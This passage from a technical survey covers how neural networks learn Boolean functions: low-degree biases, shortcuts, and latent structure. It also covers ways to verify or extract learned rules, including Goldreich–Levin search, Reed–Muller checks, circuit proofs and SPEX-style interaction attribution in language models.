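flat cost − hierarchical cost ≥ sum of the savings − d².

The d² is an upper limit on the sum of the latent bits' degrees. Only 2ᵈ observed strings are possible, so for any d + 1 observed bits, at least one pattern never occurs. As with the strings that contain few −1s, this lets us replace the parity of those bits with a combination of parities on fewer bits, so each of the d latent bits has degree at most d, however long the observed string is.

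With four latent bits, d² is 16. If the shared representation lowers the degree of each of nine tasks by 2, it saves 18 in total, so its total degree is lower by at least 2. Eight such tasks would guarantee only that its total degree is no higher.

The degrees in the representation often sum to less than d², in which case fewer tasks are enough. In the three-bit example the sum is 5, while d² is 9. Suppose the six tasks are z₁z₃, z₁z₃ + z₁, z₁z₃ + z₂, z₁z₃ + z₃, z₁z₃ + z₁z₂ and z₁z₃ + z₂z₃. Each has degree 3 in the observed bits and 2 in the latent bits, so the degrees sum to 18 for the flat solutions and 5 + 12 = 17 for the hierarchical one.

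### Which representation is cheapest

The tasks in that example all favor the latent bits, but other tasks favor the observed ones.

| Task in latent bits | Same task in observed bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | x₁ | 0 |
| z₂ | x₁x₂ | 1 |
| z₃ | x₂x₃ | 1 |
| z₁z₂ | x₂ | −1 |
| z₁z₃ | x₁x₂x₃ | 1 |
| z₂z₃ | x₁x₃ | 0 |
| z₁z₂z₃ | x₃ | −2 |

The net reduction in complexity is zero. Zhang and colleagues proved more generally that if the tasks are sampled uniformly from all functions, then as the number of tasks grows, every representation that preserves the information has the same average complexity. Learning many tasks is therefore not enough to single out the latent variables.

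A preference for low degree favors the intended structure when simple functions of the latent bits are more common among the tasks. In the main theorem, each task is generated by first drawing a maximum degree k and then a random function of the latent bits with degree at most k. As the number of tasks grows, the representation with the lowest average degree across tasks consists of the latent bits themselves, possibly reordered or negated. This follows from a counting argument. Different functions stay different when they are rewritten in terms of scrambled latent bits, so if scrambling changes the set of functions of degree at most k, it replaces some of them with functions of higher degree, which raises the average.

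The theorem also requires some tasks of degree 1, whose answers are single latent bits or weighted sums of them. Without such tasks, a scrambled representation can tie with the true one. For example, with three latent bits, a representation can swap and negate z₂ and z₃ whenever z₁ is +1. This leaves z₁z₂z₃ unchanged, so every function of degree at most 2 still has degree at most 2, and tasks of maximum degree 2 or 3 can't be used to distinguish the two representations. Zhang and colleagues expect such ties to be rare with more latent bits and conjecture that many settings don't need the degree-1 tasks.

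They tested the effect of training small networks on many tasks, using ten latent and ten observed bits. The tasks were random parities of up to two, three or four latent bits. After training, they fitted a linear function to predict the latent bits from the network's representation. Its error was much lower with 64 tasks than with one, whatever the maximum parity size.

Some of this improvement may come from tasks whose label is a single latent bit. If the sampling was uniform, 64 parities of at most two bits would include about seven of the ten latent bits as labels. With parities of up to four bits, only one or two of the 64 labels would be single latent bits, so that result is stronger evidence.

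### The same preference on different bits

Another experiment shows why recovering the latent bits is useful. The task was to compute x₁x₄x₅, which equals z₁z₅ in this dataset, and the training strings had at most two latent bits equal to −1. A network trained on the observed bits learned a lower-degree substitute and failed on strings with three or more latent bits equal to −1, while a network given the latent bits as input generalized correctly.

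The low-degree preference explains both outcomes. In the latent bits, the intended rule has degree 2, and no other function of degree 2 or less fits strings with so few −1s. In the observed bits, the rule has degree 3, and a lower-degree function can replace it. The researchers supplied the latent bits, so the experiment shows that having them helps, but not that training finds them.

### Activations, polynomials and physical laws

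All of these results measure complexity in parities, but a network's activation function may make other functions simple to represent. Zhang and colleagues modeled this as a change of basis. If each new basis function has the same degree as the parity it replaces, the simplest representation still consists of the latent bits. Otherwise, the simplest representation can scramble the latent bits, so that recovering a single one requires multiplying k bits of the representation.

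The results of the experiments on bit strings were very sensitive to the activation function, which was z² throughout. The choice of z² is a little surprising because it removes the preference for single bits over pairs in a random features model. Training all the layers apparently changes which activations work.

They also tried the idea on polynomials of one real variable, training four-layer networks on inputs between −1 and 1 and testing them between −2 and 2. ReLU networks fitted the training range but extrapolated quadratic and cubic polynomials badly, because functions made of ReLUs eventually become straight lines. Replacing a quarter of the ReLUs in each layer with z² and another quarter with z substantially reduced the error across 50 polynomials of each degree. The networks could still have fitted the data with the remaining ReLUs, so the improvement suggests that training led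 them to use the units that suited the task instead.

The same change helped transformers predict moving balls. The models saw three frames and predicted the next 29. The test balls were larger and faster than any in the million training sequences. Both models had almost no training error. The test errors are averages over five runs.

| Motion | Ordinary transformer | Modified transformer |
|---|---|---|
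| One ball falling | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Two balls colliding | 0.29 | 0.13 |

(Errors are mean squared errors.)

The errors fell by more than half, but a model that had learned the exact laws would have had errors close to zero. A falling ball's height is also a quadratic function of time, so squared units especially suit that task. The collision result is more informative, because the final velocities depend on a ratio of masses, which is not a polynomial.

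Planetary motion is a similar case. Earlier researchers had found that a transformer trained on orbits could predict future positions without learning Newton's law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) found that the solution was to build in three assumptions, rather than to use more data or a larger model. The assumptions were that nearby locations should have similar representations, that slight noise in the observations should not disrupt the predictions, and that recent events matter more than older ones. With them, the model's internal representation came much closer to the physics. These assumptions suit objects moving through space, and like the squared units, they came from people who already knew something about the answer.

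### What the argument takes for granted

The main weakness of the argument is that Zhang and colleagues assume that networks minimize realization degree, rather than deriving this from gradient descent. The evidence for a low-degree bias concerns the function that a network computes as a whole, and flat and hierarchical solutions compute the same function. A preference for low-degree outputs therefore cannot explain why a network learns one solution rather than the other. To explain that, the preference would have to apply separately to each stage inside the network, and the experiments with 64 tasks are only indirect evidence that it does.

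Realization degree also does not account for how many parities a function contains. For example, one function divides 15 bits into five groups of three, takes the majority in each group, and multiplies the five results. The flat version has degree 15, and the hierarchical version has 5 × 3 + 5 = 20. But the flat version is a sum of 4⁵ = 1,024 parities, while the hierarchical version needs only 21 in total, so the hierarchy is far simpler by number of terms, even for a single task.

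The comparison across tasks may err in the other direction. In the earlier example, each of the six flat solutions contains x₁x₂x₃, and the measure counts it six times. A real network could compute that product once and use it for all six tasks without recovering the latent bits.

Even when the hierarchical solution is the simplest, training may not find it. If a latent bit is a parity of many observed bits, gradient descent may never learn it unless the tasks also supply intermediate steps. The main theorem does not account for this difficulty. As the number of tasks grows, the complexity of the shared representation per task goes to zero, so the theorem implies a preference for the latent bits however hard they are to compute.

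### Adding up familiar combinations

A network that receives the right components can still combine them wrongly. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied this in kernel models, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The random features model is one example. Each input has several components, such as a shape and a color, and the similarity K between two inputs depends only on how many components they share.

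Any such K is a weighted count of the single components, pairs, triples and so on that the two inputs share. A training example can therefore affect the output for a new input only through the combinations they have in common. That output is a sum of values, one for each combination of the new input's components that occurred together in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

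With two components, a training pair can have its own value, so the model can fit any labels. A new pair has no such value, so its output is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). This sum is enough for adding two hidden numbers and for ordering items, because each item needs only a rank to be ordered.

It is not enough for equivalence. Suppose A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model has to say whether two items match. If training omits the pairs (A, C), (A, F), (D, C) and (D, F), the right answers for them are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Any sum of the form f₁ + f₂ satisfies

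f(A, C) + f(D, F) = f(A, F) + f(D, C),

but the right answers give 2 on the left and −2 on the right. No choice of values works, although the training pairs may contain everything needed to infer the classes.

The kernel model lacks a latent variable for each item's class. If it represented items by class, (A, C) would look just like the training pair (A, B), but it can't form that representation because its features are fixed. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, this kind of shared structure becomes worth learning when enough tasks use it.

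### Failures on tasks that sums can solve

Models can still fail on some tasks that are additive in principle. One of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples is context dependence, in which one component determines which of two others gives the answer. They traced the failures to two effects of biases in the training data. In a memorization leak, the model learns the rule but also partly memorizes the training examples, and the memorized part doesn't transfer. In shortcut bias, the model relies on a correlation that holds only in training.

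A version with three bits shows both. The answer is a when c = +1 and b when c = −1, so

f = ½a + ½b + ½ca − ½cb,

and training omits all strings with a = −1 and b = +1. The min-degree interpolator is then the intended rule itself, so an exact low-degree preference would give the faithful solution.

A finite model only approximates that preference. With the penalty nᵏ per unit of weight at degree k, as in the earlier calculation for XOR, the cheapest interpolator adds

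n/(n + 1)² · (c − ca + cb − cab)

to the intended rule. Part of this addition is a shortcut, because c alone matches the answer on two-thirds of the training strings but on none of the omitted ones. The term cab depends on all three bits at once and helps to memorize the training strings. On the omitted strings, the output keeps the right sign but shrinks to ((n − 1)/(n + 1))² of its correct size. That is 25% for 3 bits, 67% for 10 and 96% for 100.

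Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers on tasks with a similar structure. They report that the theory captured how these networks behaved on additive tasks. This is evidence that the two failure modes also occur outside kernel models, but it does not extend the impossibility result for equivalence to deep networks, because they can learn new features.

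### A prior over logical formulas

For most networks, nobody can calculate how likely random initial weights are to produce each rule. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied two-layer networks where this is possible. These networks have discrete weights and correspond one-to-one to formulas in disjunctive normal form (an OR of several ANDs), so choosing random weights is the same as choosing a random formula. XOR, for instance, is "the first and not the second, or the second and not the first". They trained the networks with a random-sampling (Monte Carlo) algorithm instead of gradient descent. The training dynamics were predictable and the learned features were interpretable, so the researchers could trace how the initial bias and the features led to generalization.

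Such a prior can favor the shortcut. Suppose a network takes two bits and outputs the OR of two hidden units. Each unit is an AND in which each bit is equally likely to appear unchanged, negated, or not at all, so there are 81 equally likely networks. If training uses XOR labels but never includes the input where both bits are true, the only functions that fit are OR, the shortcut, and XOR. Six of the networks compute OR and two compute XOR, so a method that sampled evenly from the networks that fit would choose OR three times out of four. The odds in favor of OR rise to 11 to 1 with three hidden units and about 32 to 1 with four.

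Here the function with the shorter formula also has the lower degree, but length and degree can favor different functions. Suppose the target is the AND of three bits, and the training data omit the string in which all three are false. The min-degree interpolator is then "all three bits are equal", which has degree 2, while AND has degree 3. But AND has the shorter formula, with one term instead of two.

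The prior does not always favor the shorter formula. With two hidden units of the same kind, the network computes AND only if both units use the same term. "All equal" is twice as likely because its two terms can be assigned to the units in either order. If each unit can also be switched off, and this is as likely as each of its possible terms, AND becomes more likely than "all equal" by 3 to 2.

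## Testing a trained network against a candidate rule

A shortcut that agrees with the intended rule on every input from the training source passes every test on inputs from that source. This happens, for example, when the two rules differ only if a frozen bit changes. If the rules disagree on 1% of inputs from the source, 459 random examples include at least one disagreement with 99% probability. If they disagree on 0.01%, the same probability requires about 46,000 examples.

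Detecting such a shortcut requires inputs from outside the training source. For bit strings, these are easy to generate, and the correct answers can be computed from the intended rule. Running the network on an input the tester chooses is called a query. In the four-bit pointer example, the intended rule and its substitute disagree on a quarter of all strings, so 17 queries on uniformly random strings would include at least one disagreement with 99% probability, even with 96 irrelevant bits added to the input.

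### Checking a rule that someone has named

Let f be the network's output, rounded to +1 or −1. Since a Fourier coefficient is an average over all strings, averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over m random strings gives an estimate of f̂(S). Each product lies between −1 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large error:

P(|estimate − f̂(S)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−mε²/2).

For ε = 0.1, the right side falls to 1% when m = 2 ln(200)/0.1², or about 1,060 queries. The number of bits does not appear in the formula, so 20 bits and 2,000 bits require the same number of queries. Halving ε takes four times as many. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general form of this bound and describe estimating every coefficient up to degree k as a slow way to learn functions with nearly all their weight at low degree.

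The coefficient also gives the error rate. If the network disagrees with the parity on a share δ of all strings, its coefficient is 1 − 2δ. An estimate of 0.95, accurate to within 0.1, therefore means that they agree on at least 92.5% of strings. This works for any rule h with outputs ±1, because

E[f(x)h(x)] = 1 − 2δ.

The tester can check a majority or a pointer rule with the same 1,060 queries, without computing any spectrum.

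If all 1,060 answers are right, the error rate is below 0.44% with 99% confidence. For 100-bit strings, that bound still allows more than 10²⁷ wrong answers. Ruling out all of them is much harder. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that verifying a logical rule on all inputs of a network is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true. A wrong answer is easy to confirm once found, but no known method always finds one quickly.

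### Searching for a parity that nobody has named

A tester without a candidate has many possible rules to check. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ parities of 10 bits among 100. One set of about 7,200 random strings is enough to estimate all their coefficients to within 0.1, but calculating an average for every parity takes about 10¹⁷ multiplications.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm avoids this by eliminating large groups of parities together. Split each string into its first k bits, y, and the rest, z. Choose a set J of positions among the first k. The total Fourier weight of all sets that contain exactly those positions among the first k is

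E[f(y, z) f(y′, z) χ_J(y) χ_J(y′)],

where y and y′ are independent random strings that share the same ending z. To see why, fix z and average f(y, z)χ_J(y) over y. Only the terms whose first part is J survive. The second copy squares the result, and averaging over z removes the cross terms. The average is again over numbers between −1 and 1, so sampling works as before.

The search starts with all sets in one group. It splits the group by whether the set contains bit 1, estimates the weight of each half, and discards any half with too little weight to contain a large coefficient. It then splits the remaining groups by bit 2, and so on. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes this as a branch-and-bound method. Suppose the tester wants every coefficient of at least 0.5 in magnitude, which means a weight of at least ¼, and keeps only groups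 whose weight is certain to be at least ⅛. The weights add up to 1, so at most eight groups remain after each round. For 100 bits, the search needs at most 1,600 estimates. Each estimate takes about 13,000 queries, so the whole search takes about 21 million runs of the network, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible parities.

The algorithm has to choose its queries because it needs pairs of strings with the same ending, and a random dataset contains practically none when the ending is long. A tester who can query the network can therefore find a parity that the network follows imperfectly. No fast method is known for doing this from random examples when some of the labels are wrong.

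Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, ran the algorithm on a trained network. The network encodes a 100-bit message in three blocks so that a receiver can correct transmission errors. They picked one output bit from each block. Each of these bits depends on only five neighboring input bits, but they did not give the algorithm this information.

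| Block | Large coefficients found | Share of total weight | Queries per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.81 on a parity of five bits | 66% | 200 |
| 2 | 1.0 on a parity of four bits | 100% | 25 |
| 3 | about ±0.5 on four parities of three to five bits | about 100% | 800 |

By Parseval's identity, no large coefficients are missing for blocks 2 and 3. In block 1, a third of the weight lies on other coefficients, and the negated parity matches the output on about 90% of strings. A tester should plan for more queries than these counts, because Devroye and colleagues already knew the right answers and looked for the smallest number of queries that reproduced them.

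The search can return nothing even when the network computes a simple rule. The majority of 101 bits is simple, but its largest coefficients are only about 0.08, so a search for coefficients above 0.5 misses them all. Lowering the threshold takes more queries. A variant in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) splits the groups by random linear functions instead of single bits, so the number of queries does not depend on the number of bits. But it returns only the sizes of the largest coefficients, not the parities they belong to.

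### Algebraic normal form

The Fourier expansion is not the only way to write a Boolean function as a polynomial. With bits 0 and 1, every function is also a unique XOR of ANDs, known as its algebraic normal form (ANF). The majority of three bits, for example, is

x₁x₂ ⊕ x₁x₃ ⊕ x₂x₃,

where ⊕ is XOR and a product of bits is their AND. Each AND is a monomial, and the algebraic degree is the number of bits in the largest one. No bit needs to appear twice in a monomial, since x² = x for 0 and 1.

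| Function | Fourier degree | Fourier terms | Algebraic degree | ANF monomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | 1 | 1 | n |
| AND of n bits | n | 2ⁿ | n | 1 |
| OR of n bits | n | 2ⁿ | n | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Majority of three bits | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

(The AND and OR rows assume at least two bits.)

Parity has the highest possible Fourier degree but an algebraic degree of only 1. Rules made from XORs and a few small ANDs have short algebraic normal forms (ANFs), so comparing the network's ANF with that of the intended rule looks like a natural test.

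The comparison fails as soon as the network makes a few mistakes. The coefficient of the monomial on a set S is the XOR of f(x) over all strings x whose ones lie within S. A wrong output at a string with w ones therefore changes the coefficients of all 2ⁿ⁻ʷ sets that contain those w positions. With 16 bits, one error at a string with four ones changes 4,096 coefficients, and one at the all-zero string changes all 65,536.

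In the parity of three bits, for instance, a wrong output at 000 turns x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ into

1 ⊕ x₁x₂ ⊕ x₁x₃ ⊕ x₂x₃ ⊕ x₁x₂x₃.

All three original terms are gone, although the function is still correct on seven of eight strings. The algebraic degree has risen from 1 to 3. Any odd number of errors in a parity raises the algebraic degree to n, because the coefficient of the product of all n bits is the XOR of all 2ⁿ outputs. *Properties and constructions of coincident functions* (2015) notes that half of all Boolean functions have full algebraic degree for this reason.

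The Fourier expansion reacts far less. One wrong output changes every coefficient by 2/2ⁿ, which is about 0.00003 for 16 bits.

### Verification that allows for errors

Jha (2026), in *Noise-Tolerant Verification of Compositional Boolean Recovery*, reports a network that matched a parity except for a few hundred wrong outputs, yet had an ANF with 24,998 monomials. An exact comparison would reject this network even though it had learned the rule in practice. A test based on accuracy alone may accept a shortcut that matches the target on easy inputs without computing it. Jha's method combines two checks that allow for some wrong outputs.

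The first check uses Reed–Muller codes, which engineers use to correct transmission errors. The code of order r consists of all functions with algebraic degree at most r, each written out as a list of its 2ⁿ outputs. Any two of these lists differ in at least 2ⁿ⁻ʳ places, a minimum distance that *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) uses to correct a classifier's mistakes. If the network differs from a candidate in fewer than half that many places, no other function of degree r or less can be as close. The network's error rate must therefore satisfy

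δ < 2^−(r+1).

This allows errors on up to a quarter of strings for a parity, an eighth for a rule of degree 2, and about 0.05% for a rule of degree 10.

The pointer rule and its substitute show the limit at work. In 0/1 bits they are

x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₁x₂ ⊕ x₁x₄ and x₃ ⊕ x₁x₄.

Both rules have degree 2, and they disagree on exactly a quarter of strings, the minimum for two different rules of that degree. A network that disagrees with one rule on less than an eighth of strings must therefore disagree with the other on more than an eighth.

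A candidate can pass this check without being the true rule, because the check compares it only with rules of the same or lower degree. For example, a network that computes the AND of three bits perfectly differs from "always 0" on only 12.5% of strings, so it would easily pass as a noisy version of that constant.

The second check compares Fourier coefficients. For two functions with values ±1, the squared difference is 4 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so

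Σ_S (f̂(S) − ĥ(S))² = E[(f(x) − h(x))²] = 4δ.

Three hundred errors on 16-bit strings give a squared distance of about 0.018, compared with 1 between the pointer rule and its substitute. This distance adds no information beyond the error rate, but the differences in individual Fourier coefficients show which parities the network has added or lost.

Jha tested the method on parity, modular addition and modular multiplication, treating each output bit of each task as a separate case. The checks ranked the correct rule first in 23 of 25 cases. In the other two, the network had not learned the bit, and the method correctly flagged this. But the method chose only from a small bank of plausible rules, so the result does not show that it can discover a rule nobody has proposed. If a network follows an unlisted shortcut, some listed rule will still rank first, and only a high error rate would reveal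 the mismatch.

The remaining errors followed a pattern. For modular multiplication, a simple risk score separated inputs with low failure rates from inputs with rates 3 to 10 times as high. An average error rate can hide this. For example, a network with an error rate of 1% might fail every time on the 1% of inputs where a shortcut differs from the rule.

### Equal accuracy, different functions

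When strings are short, a network can be tested on every input instead of a sample. Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, trained Transformers on 11-bit strings and ran them on all 2,048 inputs at many points during training. Each network had 11 outputs, one for the parity of the first bit, one for the parity of the first two bits, and so on. Accuracy here means the share of strings for which all 11 outputs are correct.

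To compare functions, Ma arranged the answers for one output in a table with a row for each pattern of the first five bits and a column for each pattern of the last six. For a parity, any two rows are identical or exact opposites, so the table has an effective rank of 1. The effective rank rises as the rows become less related, up to a maximum of 32. Ma averaged the effective rank over the four longest parities.

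The effective rank ranged from 1.75 to 5.68 among training checkpoints with 18% to 22% accuracy, but only from 1.15 to 1.39 among those with 88% to 92% accuracy. Some narrowing is inevitable, because two networks that are each wrong on a share δ of strings can disagree on at most 2δ of them. High accuracy therefore closely constrains the function when it is measured over the whole input space, but not when it is measured only on the training strings. When networks trained on 64 examples answered every one correctly, their median accuracy on the other strings was 5% and their median effective rank was 8.

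The effective rank also showed changes that accuracy did not. Ma made two copies of each of 25 networks trained on those 64 examples, then continued training one copy on 1,216 new strings and the other on repeats of the old ones. After 25 steps, the copies trained on new strings had an effective rank about 5 lower on average than the others, but slightly worse accuracy. Their accuracy was not clearly better until step 400.

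A test result applies only to the weights at the time of the test. Of 30 networks trained on 1,280 examples, 24 exceeded 80% accuracy and then fell below 50% by epoch 220, although the training data did not change. Twenty of those 24 also recovered by epoch 220, but none returned to exactly the same function. The overlap between the functions before the fall and after recovery implies that they give different answers on roughly 4% of strings.

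A tester who does not know the right rule can still compare several training runs. Ma (2026) trained 100 networks on the same 64 examples in a companion study, *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*. The networks all fitted the examples but gave different, confident answers on other strings. For the four longest parities, accuracy on unseen strings was at chance with up to 64 training examples and close to 100% with 256.

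When two runs disagree, at most one of them can be right everywhere. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness, because all runs can confidently agree on the same wrong function, which Ma's classification calls "systematic error". Networks that share a bias toward low-degree functions would make this error if a bit were frozen in their training data, so comparing runs would miss the kind of shortcut that the bias produces.

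### From the function to the circuit

A network that gives the correct output on all 2,048 strings may still not be structurally faithful. The tester has to intervene inside the network to find out, because neither querying it nor refitting its last layer can show whether it is.

Researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the network's behavior when they patch the rest, replacing its activity with fixed values. They usually check the circuit on a sample of inputs, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs that cover every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples.

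To obtain such a proof, they join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then determines whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. A second kind of proof keeps the example fixed and lets the units outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs from the region. This matters because a circuit may work when those units are set to zero but fail when they have realistic values.

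They compared the first kind of proof with sampling on small image classifiers, searching for 100 circuits per dataset with each method.

| Dataset | Average circuit size, sampling / proof | Circuits that held in the whole region | Seconds per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% / 100% | 0.2 / 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% / 100% | 0.3 / 612 |
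| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% / 100% | 0.1 / 991 |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% / 100% | 0.01 / 180 |

(Size is the number of neurons for digits and of image filters for the other datasets.)

Most circuits that passed on samples failed on some input close to those samples. Adding a few components fixed this, but the search took thousands of times longer. Current verification programs can't handle the largest models.

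A proof that a circuit reproduces the network does not make the circuit unique. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two input bits and six components, whose outputs the network combines by XOR:

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, and x₂ ⊕ x₂.

The whole network outputs x₂. The first component alone does the same, and so do the second and fourth together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. The first circuit suggests that the network copies x₂, while the second suggests that it combines x₁ and x₂ and then cancels x₁. The two circuits share no components, and neither works without all of its components.

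The first three components also form a working circuit. Removing any one of them breaks it, but removing the second and third together does not. A search that deletes one component at a time can therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search finds a circuit from which no set of components can be removed, provided that adding components never breaks a working circuit. They also give conditions on the two kinds of proof under which this property holds. XOR networks like this one lack the property, because adding x₁ to the circuit that copies x₂ changes the answer.

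These proofs establish that a part of the network, called a circuit, behaves like the whole network near particular inputs. They do not test whether the circuit's steps are the intended ones, and if the network follows a shortcut, the circuit will reproduce it. Several explanations can pass even a direct test for named steps, as Méloux and colleagues found for XOR.

A network can instead be built from explicit logical steps. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks*, first learn a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from examples and then convert it exactly into a ReLU network. At each stage, their method selects a few bits with high influence on the remaining errors, fits a small logical formula to those bits, and combines it with the earlier formulas by XOR. In experiments, the resulting networks outperformed ordinary ones of similar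 size in several settings with little data and did worse in others.

The method's accuracy guarantee assumes that the examples are uniformly random and that the errors remaining at each stage depend on at most log₂ n bits, where n is the string length. For 100-bit strings, the limit is six bits, so the guarantee does not cover a ten-bit parity. The method also estimates each bit's influence from pairs of training strings that differ only in that bit. If bit 2 has the same value in every training string, there are no such pairs for it, and the method could return a shortcut, even though every step of the result is explicit.

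## What carries over to large models and natural data

Computing a spectrum over all strings is informative when every string is a sensible input and someone has written down the intended rule. Natural images and text rarely meet either condition.

In black-and white images, where each pixel is a bit, neighboring pixels usually match. If two neighbors x₁ and x₂ agree 95% of the time, their product x₁x₂ averages 0.9, so this two-bit parity is almost constant, and x₁x₂x₃ is almost the same function as x₃. Parities are orthogonal only when all strings are equally likely, and on these images a function's degree is a poor measure of its complexity. If the bits were biased but independent, subtracting each bit's average would restore orthogonality, but there is no equally simple fix for bits that depend on each other.

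Most strings are also meaningless. A handwritten digit with 28 × 28 binary pixels is one of about 10²³⁶ possible patterns, and nearly all the others look like static. Training gives a network no feedback on its answers to static, but those answers dominate an average over all patterns.

### Restricting the spectrum to realistic inputs

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* handles meaningless inputs by changing the function under study. Its method, ActSpec, treats each neuron in a layer as a bit (on or off) and looks for groups of neurons that jointly influence the output. It sets the function to 0 on every pattern that does not occur in real data, so that only realistic patterns contribute to a coefficient:

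ĝ(S) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ f(x) χ_S(x), over realistic x only.

The altered function g still has a unique expansion, but many of its parities become redundant. In the paper's example, only four of the 32 strings of five bits are realistic. On these, x₁ and x₂ vary freely, x₃ and x₄ both equal x₁x₂, x₅ is always +1, and the output equals x₃. Eight parities then have the same coefficient, 4/32 = ⅛: x₃, x₄, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃x₄, and each of these multiplied by x₅. The expansion therefore makes the rule appear to involve all five bits, even though x₃ alone predicts the output perfectly.

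ActSpec therefore adds a filter to the Goldreich–Levin search. The filter leaves a neuron out of a group if the neuron's state never changes or is predictable from neurons already in the group. In one test, the researchers gave a network an extra input that was always 1. Eight standard methods for scoring inputs all rated it important, and often the most important, while ActSpec ignored it.

Ignoring a constant input makes sense when describing how a network behaves on realistic data, but it hides shortcuts that a frozen bit produces. If ActSpec analyzed the pointer example only on the training strings, it would discard bit 2 and give the same result for the intended rule and the substitute.

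Reducing neurons to on or off can also lose information, although in these experiments each on/off pattern corresponded to a unique set of activation values. The largest test used RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuned to recognize emotions. ActSpec found groups of up to four neurons in one layer, and changing them altered the classification of 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. But changing a whole group gave a different result from changing its neurons one at a time in only 0.96% of cases, so there was little sign that the neurons had a combined effect beyond their individual ones.

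### Hiding parts of a language model's input

Choosing different bits makes the uniform distribution usable again. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) splits a text into n words or sentences and uses one bit per part to set whether the model receives that part or a placeholder. The function's value is a number the model produces, such as its score for "positive review" or the log-probability of the answer it gave to the full text. Researchers can sample uniformly from the 2ⁿ possible masks, so the parities are orthogonal. A coefficient on several words measures an effect they have only in combination, as with the double negative "never fails".

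Like HashWH, SPEX uses structured sets of inputs, here masks, that reveal only the sum of each of 256 groups of coefficients. When a group contains a single large coefficient, SPEX can identify the words it belongs to. Flipping a chosen set of bits in every mask reverses the coefficient's sign if an odd number of those bits belong to its words, so each flip shows whether that number is odd or even. SPEX chooses the flips according to an error-correcting code, so it can tolerate some errors in these results, and it repeats the process with three random groupings. In the main experiments this took about 16,000 runs of the model for texts of around ten parts and 43,000 for texts of 1,000 to 2,000, whereas 1,000 words contain 166 million sets of three.

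The experiments also give a rough degree profile for language models. For comparison, Kang and colleagues fitted the best polynomial of each degree to the model's outputs on uniformly random masks. Each fit's R², the share of output variance the polynomial explains, estimates the share of nonconstant Fourier weight at or below that degree.

| Highest degree allowed | Movie reviews of 8–15 words | Questions on 8–15 sentences |
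|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 38% |
| 2 | 96% | 63% |
| 3 | 99% | 77% |
| 4 | 100% | 84% |

DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, classified the short reviews, and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Judging a short review is close to adding up the effects of single words. On HotpotQA, most of the weight is on terms that involve two or more sentences, so low degree is partly a property of the task.

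On longer texts, the polynomial fits required too much computation and SPEX explained less of the output. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, its R² was 71% with about 82 coefficients, compared with 59% for the best method that scores words separately. Its R² ranged from 57% to 87% on HotpotQA and from 48% to 67% on DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic. The unexplained part could consist of many small coefficients or of large parities, and we can't tell which from these results.

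Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by exploiting a regularity in the coefficients. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when a set of parts had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the sets with one part removed did too. Decision trees learn this staircase pattern easily, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs on random masks. It then calculates the coefficients from the trees, and about 200 coefficients were enough.

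This resembles the staircases that gradient descent learns well, but masking can create the same pattern. If a model responds to a three-word phrase only when all three words are visible, its response is an AND of three bits, which has a coefficient of ⅛ on every subset of those bits, however the model learned the phrase. ProxySPEX also did poorly on artificial functions made of ten separate parities of five bits, so it could miss a model's reliance on an isolated parity.

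*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are large. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), Thies, Baniecki and colleagues replaced ProxySPEX's Fourier step, in which the amount of computation can grow like 4ᵈ for trees of depth d, with a faster exact calculation of related scores. Their method had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets.

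Modeling interactions is not always worth the extra computation, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needs for math problems. A method that scores each head separately searched all 1,024 heads in 300 runs and did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 runs on 96 heads. Those 500 runs were only a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues had used for a search of that size.

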